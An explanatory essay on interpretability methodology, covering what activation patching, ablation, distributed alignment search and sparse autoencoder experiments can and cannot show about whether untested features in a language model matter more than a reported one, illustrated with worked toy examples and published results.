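# The untested-feature problem: what causal experiments on a neural network can rule out

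## What a causal experiment on a model shows

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Much of its evidence comes from causal experiments, in which a researcher changes something inside a network while it processes an input, then compares the output with that of an unaltered run. If the outputs differ, the change caused the difference. The untested-feature problem is whether a positive result for one feature can show that no untested feature matters as much or more. The name is descriptive, not an established term.

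### Internal states and features

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then adds to these vectors. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) analyzes three models, including Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers and 512 numbers per token. The model uses the final vector at the last token to compute a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next. The vector at a given token after a given layer is the model's internal state at that location.

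Reading such a state one number at a time rarely reveals much, partly because a meaningful quantity may lie along any direction in the space of states. Suppose a network stores "noun", "singular" and "animal" on three separate axes. One can rewrite the network so that these concepts lie along combinations of those axes without changing its outputs, as long as no non-linear step intervenes. From here on, a *feature* is a property of the input that an internal state encodes, together with the part of the state that carries it. For grammatical number, the property might be "the subject is plural", and the part might be a direction along which states for plural subjects lie further out than states for singular ones. A common way to find candidate directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each state using a few directions from a large dictionary.

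Finding grammatical number in a model's internal state does not show that the model uses it. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the internal state, but as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes, a probe gives only an upper bound on the relevant information that the model could use. The paper also describes an experiment that changed the internal state of an LSTM, an older type of language model. The experimenters shifted the pattern that a probe had found toward the right answer, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects.

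### One patching run, in numbers

That nudge was an *intervention*, in which the experimenter sets part of the model's internal state to a value it would not have had on that input, then lets the model continue running. Interventions rely on an everyday notion of cause. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) follows the philosopher James Woodward in treating causes as difference-makers, so explaining an output means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. We can seldom check such answers for the weather or an economy, but we can for a neural network, because we can set any internal number to any value and run the same input again.

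Most causal experiments on a model use *ablation* or *patching*. Ablation removes a part's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. Patching copies a part's value from a run on one input into a run on another. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates patching with a model that has to continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are".

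The following hypothetical run uses logits invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and it counts "manager" and "managers" as one token each.

| Run | Logit of "is" | Logit of "are" | "is" minus "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager", undisturbed | 14.0 | 11.0 | +3.0 |
| "The managers", undisturbed | 10.5 | 13.5 | −3.0 |
| "The manager", whole state at the noun replaced | 10.5 | 13.5 | −3.0 |
| "The manager", one direction at the noun replaced | 12.0 | 12.6 | −0.6 |

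The experimenter first runs both inputs and stores the internal state at the noun after a middle layer, h_A for the singular input and h_B for the plural. The output measure is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", so it is positive when the singular verb is more likely.

The next run uses "The manager" with h_B in place of h_A. The result matches the undisturbed plural run exactly, because the only other token, "The", is the same in both inputs and the model processes tokens from left to right. The measure changes by −6.0. This is the *total effect*, the change from replacing the whole internal state at a location.

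Then the experimenter replaces one direction only. If v is a vector of length one pointing along the suspected plural feature, the new state is

h_A + ((h_B − h_A) · v) v,

which takes the plural value along v and keeps the singular value along every direction at right angles to it. The measure drops from +3.0 to −0.6, and the model now prefers "are". The *intervention effect* of this feature is −3.6, or 60% of the total effect. (An intervention effect need not equal what the part contributes when nobody interferes.)

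### From one swap to a whole algorithm

Researchers often want to claim that a network follows an intelligible procedure, such as working out whether the subject is plural and then picking the verb to match. This is a stronger claim than "this direction moves the verb". *Causal abstraction* is a way to test such claims. It counts a network as implementing a simpler algorithm if matching interventions on both give matching outputs. The algorithm here has one internal variable, the subject's number. If the input is "The manager" but that variable is overwritten with its value from "The managers", the algorithm returns "are". If the same swap in the corresponding part of the network also yields "are", their outputs match on that test.

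*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of test interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. In practice, the score covers only the interventions that somebody ran. For this reason, the formal definition in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) includes a probability distribution over interventions. A different mix of tests can give a different score.

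The result of a causal experiment depends heavily on what counts as the "corresponding part". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network small enough to work through by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to give two hidden units. The network then adds the units, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive.

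On the input (0, 1), the network's hidden units have values −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −0.34 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −1.2, which gives the correct answer, "false". Suppose we replace the first unit's value with 0.60, its value on the input (1, 1). An algorithm that stores its two inputs separately and then combines them would switch to "true" after this swap. The network's output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false", so the algorithm seems to be the wrong description. But if we undo the 20-degree rotation, swap the first of the resulting coordinates, and reapply the rotation, the output is 0.08, which is "true". The network also agrees with the algorithm on every other swap made this way. Both experiments use the same network and algorithm but swap values in different coordinates.

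An *alignment map* is an invertible function that re-expresses a model's internal state so that chosen coordinates stand for an algorithm's variables. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) holds the network fixed and trains the map until swaps in those coordinates reproduce, as nearly as possible, what the algorithm predicts. The map in the 2023 paper is a rotation. Non-linear maps are also possible, but they raise additional difficulties.

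In the manager example, DAS would assign some coordinates to number and leave the rest unassigned. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these remaining coordinates as a subspace assumed to be causally irrelevant in DAS. Moving the number coordinates from B into A produces the same state as moving all the other coordinates from A into B. A perfect score over every ordered pair of inputs therefore shows that swapping all the remaining coordinates together never changes the verb on those inputs. It doesn't show whether some of them have large effects that cancel out, or whether another choice of coordinates would have scored equally well.

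Geiger and colleagues found a version of this problem in a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differed by a single word. DAS found a set of coordinates that behaved like a variable for "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 100%. They then trained a second rotation inside that set, which split it almost perfectly (97 to 98%) into a record of one word's identity and a record of the other's. The IIA score was accurate, but the apparent entailment feature consisted of the identities of the two words.

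### Five claims that one run may seem to support

Go back to the run in which one direction moved the measure by −3.6. A write-up might draw any of the following from it.

1. Effect: the feature makes some difference to the verb.
2. Dependence: without this feature the model would not choose its verbs as it does.
3. Share: the feature carries 60% of the effect.
4. Rank: the feature has the largest effect of any.
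5. Exclusivity: the feature is the only cause.

A causal experiment shows that an effect exists if it finds one input and one intervention that changes the model's output on that input. Later experiments may show that the effect is small or limited to unusual inputs, but they can't show that it never occurred.

Dependence asks for more, because pushing a behaviour around is possible without the behaviour relying on the thing one pushes. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, has a clear case. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In six language models Schiffman isolated a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions at the final token, and flipping the state within it made the models give the wrong name. Yet removing the subspace left the behaviour largely intact. In the manager example, then, an experimenter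 who wants to claim dependence should also ablate the direction, putting nothing contrary in its place, and see whether the right verb survives. (A surviving verb would not clear the feature of involvement either, since several causes may be present together, each of them enough for the effect.)

The share is the easiest of these numbers to misread, though it looks the most informative. A share of 60% means that one intervention had an effect 60% as large as the total effect, but most people take it to mean that only 40% is left for everything else. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured such shares for number features in Pythia-70m's embedding layer, where the model first looks up its vectors. They swapped each feature's value between a singular and a plural version of a sentence and recorded how much of the gap in verb preference the swap closed. For sentences of the type "The men that the dog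 sees", eight features closed 64, 55, 53, 53, 45, 40, 30 and 20% of the gap when the experimenters made plural sentences singular. These shares add up to 360%. In Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, one feature closed 110% of the gap on another sentence type, and a second feature closed 64% on the same sentences.

These figures also show how badly wrong a claim about a feature's rank can be. Suppose an analyst had tested only one of the two features at 53%, the one that responds mostly to plural nouns for people, such as "women" or "children". The analyst would have correctly found that a single direction closes over half the gap, which is a respectable result by the standards of the field. But three other features in the same layer would have done as well or better, and the analyst's data would have contained no evidence of them.

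The same logic applies to the invented run. Rank means that every other candidate has a smaller effect than the reported feature, and exclusivity means that every other candidate has none. Both are claims about features the experimenter did not touch. Let w be a second direction, at right angles to v. Patching w alone might give −4.8, a larger effect than the reported feature's, and this would not conflict with the table, because the table has no run in which w changed and v did not. If effects added up, the table would constrain only the combined effect of everything other than v, which would have to be the missing −2.4. The direction w could still contribute −4.0 if a third direction contributed +1.6.

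Some published claims come close to exclusivity, and some of these have far better evidence than one patch. Schiffman reports that a single axis governs subject-verb agreement in the same six models, which range from GPT-2 Small to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The score is the probability that a model leans further toward plural verbs on a plural prompt than on a singular one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score stays at 0.91 or above when everything at the location except the axis is removed. It falls to 0.25 or below when only the axis is removed, and to 0.10 or below when the axis is flipped.

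These tests cover more than the axis, since keeping only the axis means ablating everything else at that location at once. They are also evidence against a second direction, at right angles to the axis, that could maintain agreement on its own, because removing the axis should then have done little harm. They don't show that nothing else matters. The score of 0.25 after the removal is below chance, so something that remains still varies with the subject's number and pushes toward the wrong verb. Schiffman's prompts include phrases like "The key next to the cabinets", and the distracting second noun may be the source, though this is an inference and not a result of the paper. Schiffman calls necessity, sufficiency and control an incomplete vocabulary for describing a mechanism.

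### The problem stated exactly

One paper reports a single dominant axis for English grammar in language models, and another reports eight overlapping features. These findings don't contradict each other because they answer different questions. Solinsky and Pakhomov counted dictionary entries at the subject noun, at the bottom of the network, while Schiffman looked for compact subspaces at the last token in late layers. The untested-feature problem has no answer until one specifies five things.

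The *location* is the token and layer at which the experimenter intervenes. A feature with no rival at one location may have several at another, and evidence from one does not carry over to the other.

The *candidate class* is the declared set of features that a study treats as possible answers, such as single neurons, attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), entries in an autoencoder's dictionary, or all directions in a layer. The choice of class matters in the 20-degree network, where a search over single neurons would have missed what a search over rotated coordinates finds. A class of all directions also includes directions very close to the reported one, with almost the same effect, so an analyst who uses it should say how different a feature has to be to count as another feature.

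A causal experiment can miss a feature's effect on inputs it doesn't include. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that Pythia-70m uses to produce plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb. If an experiment used only "The manager" and "The managers" as inputs, this feature would appear to have no effect.

"Is" and "are" differ in number, but a preference for either over other verbs also depends on tense and construction, as in "is walking" and "are walking". Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore built their measure from 367 verb pairs. Schiffman's score uses four verb forms, although the steering effect carried over to other verbs.

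Ablation and patching may rank the same features differently, and so may patches in opposite directions. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which studies agreement across languages, copies attention-head outputs from a clean run into a corrupted one, whereas the manager example copies a contrary value into a clean run. The strongest Pythia feature above closes 64% of the gap when patched to make a plural sentence singular, but 21% when patched to make a singular sentence plural. For one Gemma feature, reversing the direction lowers the figure from 64% to slightly below zero.

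With all five fixed, write E(f) for the size of the average change in the output measure when the experimenter intervenes on feature f. The experiment yields E(f) for the reported feature, and perhaps for a few more. The *untested remainder* is everything at the studied location, and in the candidate class, that the experiment did not intervene on. A *rival feature* is any g in that remainder with E(g) ≥ E(f). The untested-feature problem is then the question whether the measured values exclude every rival:

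does E(g) < E(f) hold for all untested g in the class?

The measured values alone don't constrain E(g), the effect of an untested feature g. That requires a further premise connecting tested features to untested ones, and anyone who claims rank or exclusivity for a tested feature should state it. Mueller makes a similar point, warning that without tests of all possible combinations of components, there is no guarantee of recovering the full mechanism behind a behaviour. Mueller's warning is about missing parts of a mechanism, and it is a further inference that those parts may outrank the reported ones.

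An experiment can do without a premise by testing the whole class. Solinsky and Pakhomov did this for the embedding layers of their two larger models. They first used a low-compute filter based on gradients (estimates of how the output responds to very small changes) to pick out promising features. They then measured all 16,384 dictionary entries for Gemma-2-2b and all 32,768 for Llama-3.1-8b, one at a time, and found important number features that the filter had missed. They can say which single entry in each dictionary ranks highest on those sentences and with that measure, but they did not test directions that lie between two entries.

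## Why the list of candidate features cannot be completed

Solinsky and Pakhomov could rank every entry in two dictionaries because each dictionary is a finite list and testing every entry once is feasible. Few classes of candidate features can be tested this exhaustively. An analyst who wants to rule out rival features by testing all of them must first list them, and nobody knows how to do that for a trained language model.

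### Sets of components

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, so ablating the heads one at a time takes 144 experiments. But several heads may produce a behaviour jointly, so sets of heads are candidates too. There are 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Since each head is either in a set or out of it, there are 2^144 sets in all, or about 2 × 10^43. Testing them all at a billion experiments per second would take about 7 × 10^26 years.

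For a small model and a short list of prompts, researchers can test every pair of components and, with patience, every triple. Beyond that, they need a shortcut. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, existing methods score each component by itself and use the scores to decide which ones belong to the circuit, the part of the network that produces the behaviour. This assumes that a component with no effect by itself also has none in combination with others. A claim about untested candidates needs an assumption of this kind, but this one may be false.

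Attention heads are also a coarse unit. The feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, which process each token separately, have 36,864 neurons and therefore about 680 million possible pairs of neurons.

### Directions, subspaces and curves

The internal state of GPT-2 small at one token and layer is a vector of 768 numbers. The directions in that space form a continuum, so counting them requires a rule for when two directions differ. Studies that compare features often use the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They treat a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match. This rule is loose because it matches directions up to about 45 degrees apart. In a plane, if a direction and its opposite count as one, two directions at right angles would be enough to match every other direction.

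In 768 dimensions the same loose rule gives a very different count. The share of all directions that have a cosine of at least c with a given one is at most

(1 − c²)^(d/2)

in d dimensions, for values of c up to about 0.7. With c = 0.7 and d = 768 this is 0.51^384, which is less than 10^−112. A list with a match for every direction would therefore need more than 10^111 entries, for one token at one layer.

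If everything after the studied layer were linear, algebra would find the direction with the largest effect among infinitely many candidates, without any search. But the later layers of a language model are not linear, so a method like DAS adjusts a direction gradually and returns the best one it reaches, with no proof that a better one doesn't exist.

A feature also doesn't have to be a single direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace of a model's representation, which may be the raw state or the output of a learned map. A subspace can be a plane or a larger space, and the learned map also allows curves. Weekdays are a standard example. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an earlier finding that GPT-2's states for the names of weekdays, as reconstructed from a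 cluster of dictionary entries, form a cycle. Moving from one day to the next is a step around a ring, so no single direction tracks the day of the week. An analyst who adds rings to the candidate class has no obvious reason to stop there. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if there is no limit on the permitted curves.

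### Concepts without an inventory

A feature also involves a property of the input, and researchers have no complete list of such properties to test. This matters most in tests of causal abstraction, where researchers must propose an algorithm before they can look for it in the network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call proposing an algorithm "highly ad hoc" and add that for complex tasks it is often unclear how to formulate a plausible candidate.

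For their experiments, Sun and Toneva devised six algorithms by hand for a simple task, deciding whether a sequence of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the sequence and compare the result with 1, 2, …, 10, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Nothing in the task shows that these six are the only possible algorithms.

They then tried to do without the list. Their procedure makes variants of each model by changing components that have no causal role in the behaviour, then tests whether a model's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, the test shouldn't tell them apart, and the score is close to 1. The scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task in which John gives Mary a drink,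 models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.13 against each other, and 0.73 and 0.92 within their families. So it seems possible to tell whether two models work alike without naming an algorithm, but this doesn't rank the features inside either model.

A model may also track properties that people have no word for. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. What researchers can discover in a model likewise depends on which manipulations they have. Joshi and colleagues describe conditions under which a list of learned features is provably right, up to reordering and rescaling, but the guarantee covers only what varies in the data. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, the method recovers only a mixture of the two.

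### Inputs nobody tried

An explanation can pass every test on one set of inputs and still be wrong about how the network works. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, gives a minimal example. A model has two inputs that are equal in every case considered, and its output depends only on the first. According to the post, an explanation that attributes the output to the second input still satisfies the formal conditions for causal abstraction, because they require matching interventions on intermediate variables and leave the inputs as they are. Changing one input without the other would expose the mistake, but that would mean testing a case outside the original set.

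The comments on the post extend this to any finite set of inputs. If an explanation of a network holds on n inputs, one can always construct a second network that matches the first on those inputs but differs on another, where the explanation fails. An experiment can miss a feature for the same reason. For example, a test on two-word prompts would miss Pythia-70m's feature for subjects separated from their verbs.

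One commenter proposed adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author agreed that this would make the predictions correct but denied that it would make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. The condition is mostly sufficient for claims about rank, since it limits them to the inputs that support them, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to claim more. In the agreement example, "The manager" and "The managers" can't separate the number of the subject from the number of the most recent noun, but a phrase like "The key next to the cabinets" can. However, someone has to think of that confusion before they can test for it, and each new sentence separates only the features that have different values in it.

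### What a learned dictionary leaves out

A sparse autoencoder seems to offer a way out, because it replaces the continuum of directions with a list. It approximates each internal state h as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where b and the directions d₁ to d_m are the same for every input and the weights z₁ to z_m depend on the input. Training looks for directions that make the approximation close while most weights are zero on any one token. The number of directions usually exceeds the number of dimensions, and this is why the answer isn't unique. As *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, points out, infinitely many dictionaries can reach the same accuracy and sparsity.

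Leask and colleagues asked whether such dictionaries contain the basic units of a model's computation. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

One test of completeness used eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries. It inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then reconstructed the model's states better. An entry that repeats something already present makes the reconstruction worse, because the same information now counts twice. Entries with no close match tended to improve it. The 1,536-entry dictionary had 657 entries with no close match in the 768-entry one. One was for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. A larger dictionary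 can thus capture features that a smaller one misses, but reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 entries, which suggests that the largest dictionary was incomplete too.

Larger dictionaries can also replace simple features with combinations of them, a defect that matters more for ranking. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes, and only colour affects the output. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and shape. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that each input activates one entry instead of two. If shapes are equally common, ablating "blue square" affects a third of the blue inputs, and its average effect over all blue inputs is a third of the effect of ablating blue itself. Even if an experimenter tested all nine entries and ranked them correctly, the list would omit the most important feature.

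This colour example is hypothetical, but Leask and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT-2. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries to test whether the entries were themselves combinations. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. A language model that read only the descriptions of an entry's parts picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these decompositions are partial. The study also covers only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

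Even when its size is fixed, the dictionary is not unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initialization. They matched entries between the two dictionaries in two ways, first by the directions that the entries add to the reconstruction and then by the directions that determine when the entries respond. They counted an entry as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160m, 42% of entries were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries, 30% were.

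Training more dictionaries makes the list more complete, but slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160m, about 35% of the entries in any one still had no match in the other eight. This share fell as dictionaries were added, but the curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero. Many of the unmatched entries made sense to a reader, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, so they can't all be dismissed as noise. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and dictionaries trained for longer overlapped more.

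In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether dictionary entries that rarely reappear across autoencoders matter to the model. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each entry of one dictionary had a match in the others. They called an entry stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. (Their matching rule was less strict than Paulo and Belrose's, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.) They then removed entries from the reconstruction, fed the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Removing unstable entries worsened predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four unstable entries for every stable one to make up for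 the unstable entries' lower activity.

This is the best evidence so far that the features one dictionary misses by chance are mostly minor. But it concerns average prediction over ordinary text, while a claim about rank usually concerns one behaviour. The unstable entries were active on about 0.2% of tokens and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Such features hardly matter to average prediction, but they could matter a good deal in a study of plural endings.

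Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries together covered much the same subspace in every dictionary. They reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the autoencoders recovered them almost every time. The other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders found structure there too, but they divided the plane differently from run to run, and an entry reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability in real models arises this way. Where it does, which entry in the plane has the largest effect depends on the training run, and the better candidate may be the whole plane, which the dictionary doesn't list.

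All these comparisons match entries by direction, but two entries with the same direction can respond to different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compared effects in two vision models. Li ablated an entry, separately ablated its closest match in another dictionary, and compared the resulting changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change, so a match with an effect in the same direction and half as large would just pass. Depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. When Li kept the directions but shuffled which entries responded to which tokens, no pair passed.

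These results suggest that Solinsky and Pakhomov's exhaustive ranking for Gemma-2-2b depends on the training run. Another run would probably have given them a different set of 16,384 entries, some with no counterpart in the first list and some with a counterpart that has a different effect when ablated.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make dictionaries agree, such as anchoring entries to typical data points, imposing an order on them, or pooling the entries of many runs, but agreement would not make the list complete. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an older type of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of the weights, had almost no unstable entries (0.3%). At similar sparsity, however, it captured 83% of the variance in the states, against 89% for the less stable type, so its list leaves more out. Every run can also make the same mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence*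 (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that if two features always occur together in the data, training for reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. This is the same problem as the two equal inputs, and retraining with new random numbers will not reveal it.

### Listing everything in a tiny network

Complete lists exist for networks that are small enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of two to five neurons to compute logic gates, including XOR, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. These networks have only four possible input combinations, so an experimenter can test all of them, and all sixteen ordered pairs for patching. The researchers also restricted the explanations to logic gates, which made the list of concepts finite.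 These limits removed most of the sources of openness described above.

The researchers used two strategies, the first of which started from circuits. They deleted neurons and connections in every combination, ran each remaining circuit as its own network, and called it perfect if it still computed the gate without error. For each perfect circuit, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' values.

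The second strategy started from algorithms, namely the 56 formulas that build XOR from AND, OR and NOT within the allowed depth. For each formula, the researchers looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%, and they kept only alignments that met a condition against double counting.

In one network with three neurons per hidden layer, the researchers' first strategy found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Their second strategy found 159 perfect alignments, although they had tried only two formulas. In another network of the same size, they found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings, and 12 perfect alignments across 4 of the 56 formulas.

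Some tied interpretations differ only in where the reader divides a neuron's high values from its low ones. In the second network, one hidden neuron takes its highest value when both inputs are false, a middle value when one is true, and its lowest value when both are true. The neuron computes "neither" if the line falls between the high and middle values, and "not both" if it falls between the middle and low values. Both readings fit the data, and a few such choices per circuit quickly multiply the number of possible interpretations.

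Some ties are close to differences in wording. Two of the four formulas that fitted the second network are

(not both) and (at least one)

not (both or neither),

which are equivalent by an elementary rule of logic. In one pair of alignments, the same two neurons carry the two steps of either formula, with the labels reversed. Many of the perfect circuits must also overlap heavily, given that the network has only six hidden neurons to choose from. So the totals overstate how many truly different mechanisms there are.

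Other ties aren't resolved this way. For the first formula, the step "at least one" aligned perfectly with both the first and third neurons of the first hidden layer. An experimenter who had tested only the third neuron would have found an IIA of 100% and might well have concluded that the network stores this step there, without learning that the first neuron had the same score.

The researchers then varied the networks and the training.

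| Change | Explanations found from circuits | Alignments found from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 5 neurons instead of 2 | median rises from 38 to 910,000 | median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| One network learns several gates at once | fewer, up to four gates | fewer, up to four gates |
| Noise added to the training inputs | mean rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | no clear change (9.86 and 9.89) |
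| Training to a lower error | little change once the error is low | slightly fewer algorithms at the lowest errors |
| More uneven mix of training inputs | more | no clear change |

Size had by far the largest effect. The counts from circuits are lower bounds, because for this series the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. The ambiguity did not depend on training, since some networks with random weights happened to compute a gate and also had several explanations.

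Even if someone measured every candidate in the class, E(g) < E(f) might not hold for every previously untested g, because several candidates could tie for first place. However, the ties in these experiments are between explanations that pass a yes-or-no test, not between measured effects. A finer measure, such as a difference in logits, might separate two neurons that both flip a one-bit output.

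### From six neurons to a language model

Nobody can repeat the enumeration on a large network. The closest attempt in the paper used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, and then a narrow tail of three layers with 3 neurons each and one output. The researchers enumerated circuits in the tail alone and found 3,209 that worked. Any working circuit in the first part can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209. The ambiguity can therefore occur inside a larger network trained on real images. But the ambiguous part is tiny, and the researchers built it that way, so we can't infer from this result how common such ambiguity is in ordinary networks.

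There are reasons to expect fewer ties in a language model. Networks that learned several gates had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity, and a language model learns a huge number of tasks at once. It also has far more inputs on which an explanation can fail, and each output is about 50,000 scores, whereas XOR outputs one bit. But the number of explanations also rose by a factor of more than 20,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and a single state in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger. Méloux and his colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away with size has to explain why it would. We can more safely conclude that a perfect score for one explanation of GPT-2 is not evidence that the others would have failed, because many incompatible explanations can reach zero circuit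 error or an IIA of 100%.

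## Causes missed when features are tested one at a time

When there are few candidates, such as the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an analyst can test each one and rank the results. The ranking can still be badly wrong, because a part of a network can matter a great deal but show no effect when the experimenter changes only that part. Mueller traces this failure to the theory of causation that underlies ablation and patching.

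### The counterfactual theory

The theory goes back to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that without the cause the effect would never have existed. The philosopher David Lewis made the idea precise in 1973. By his definition, as Mueller reports it, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Ablation tests the second condition by removing C and checking whether E still occurs.

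Lewis held that counterfactual dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. One event can cause another through a chain of steps, each depending on the one before, even if the last step doesn't depend on the first. A researcher who ablates parts one at a time and discards every part without an effect is therefore applying a stricter standard than Lewis's. Lewis later extended his account from whether an event happens to how and when it happens, which suits outputs like logits better.

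### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller takes his main example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the shattering depends on neither throw. Yet it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. The case is an example of *overdetermination*, in which several causes are present together and each is enough to produce the effect.

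A toy model makes the problem easy to compute. Let a and b be two features that are either on (1) or off (0), and let the output be

y = min(1, a + b).

With both features on, y is 1. If we ablate only a, y is min(1, 0 + 1), which is still 1. Ablating only b also leaves y at 1. Ablating both lowers y to 0, so the total effect is 1, but testing one feature at a time assigns each a 0% share of it.

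If we add a third feature with a small effect of its own, so that y = min(1, a + b) + 0.1c, ablating c lowers y by 0.1. Testing one feature at a time therefore ranks c first, because a and b each score zero. Ablating a and b together lowers y by 1, ten times as much as ablating c.

Injection reveals what ablation missed. Start from an input on which a and b are both off, so that y = min(1, a + b) is 0, and switch on a alone. The output jumps to 1. It does the same for b. (Injection has the opposite fault, since it credits each of the two features with the whole effect, and their shares add up to 200%.)

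Mueller describes how testing neurons one at a time could miss a cause in a real network. Two neurons both excite a third, whose response levels off once one of them is active. Ablating either neuron alone then changes little. The two needn't have the same function in general. For example, one might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms. Both may help the model answer with the name of a country, and they may be interchangeable on a narrow set of questions.

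### A backup that the main cause suppresses

Suppose instead that Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle was and breaks nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. This is *preemption*: one cause produces the effect and suppresses a backup that would otherwise have produced it. A second toy model has this structure:

y = a + 0.6b(1 − a).

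The factor (1 − a) switches off b's contribution whenever a is on. The table gives the drop in y for each ablation when both features are initially on.

| Ablation | y = min(1, a + b) | y = a + 0.6b(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | 0 | 0.4 |
| b alone | 0 | 0 |
| b, after a | 1 | 0.6 |
| a, after b | 1 | 1 |

An analyst who ablates the second model's features one at a time will report a, with an effect of 0.4, and dismiss b. But b is a backup for a, and ablating b once a is gone has an effect of 0.6, which is larger than the effect reported for the main cause.

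That comparison understates a's relative effect, because the two figures come from different conditions. If the other feature is off, a is worth 1 and b is worth 0.6. If the other feature is on, a is worth 0.4 and b is worth 0. Feature a has the larger effect in both cases, so an analyst could test the whole class by single ablation and correctly rank a first. But the analyst would be wrong to treat the 0.4 as a measure of what a does, or to conclude from the 0 that b could not do as much. Anyone who ranks features should therefore report which others were on when each effect was measured.

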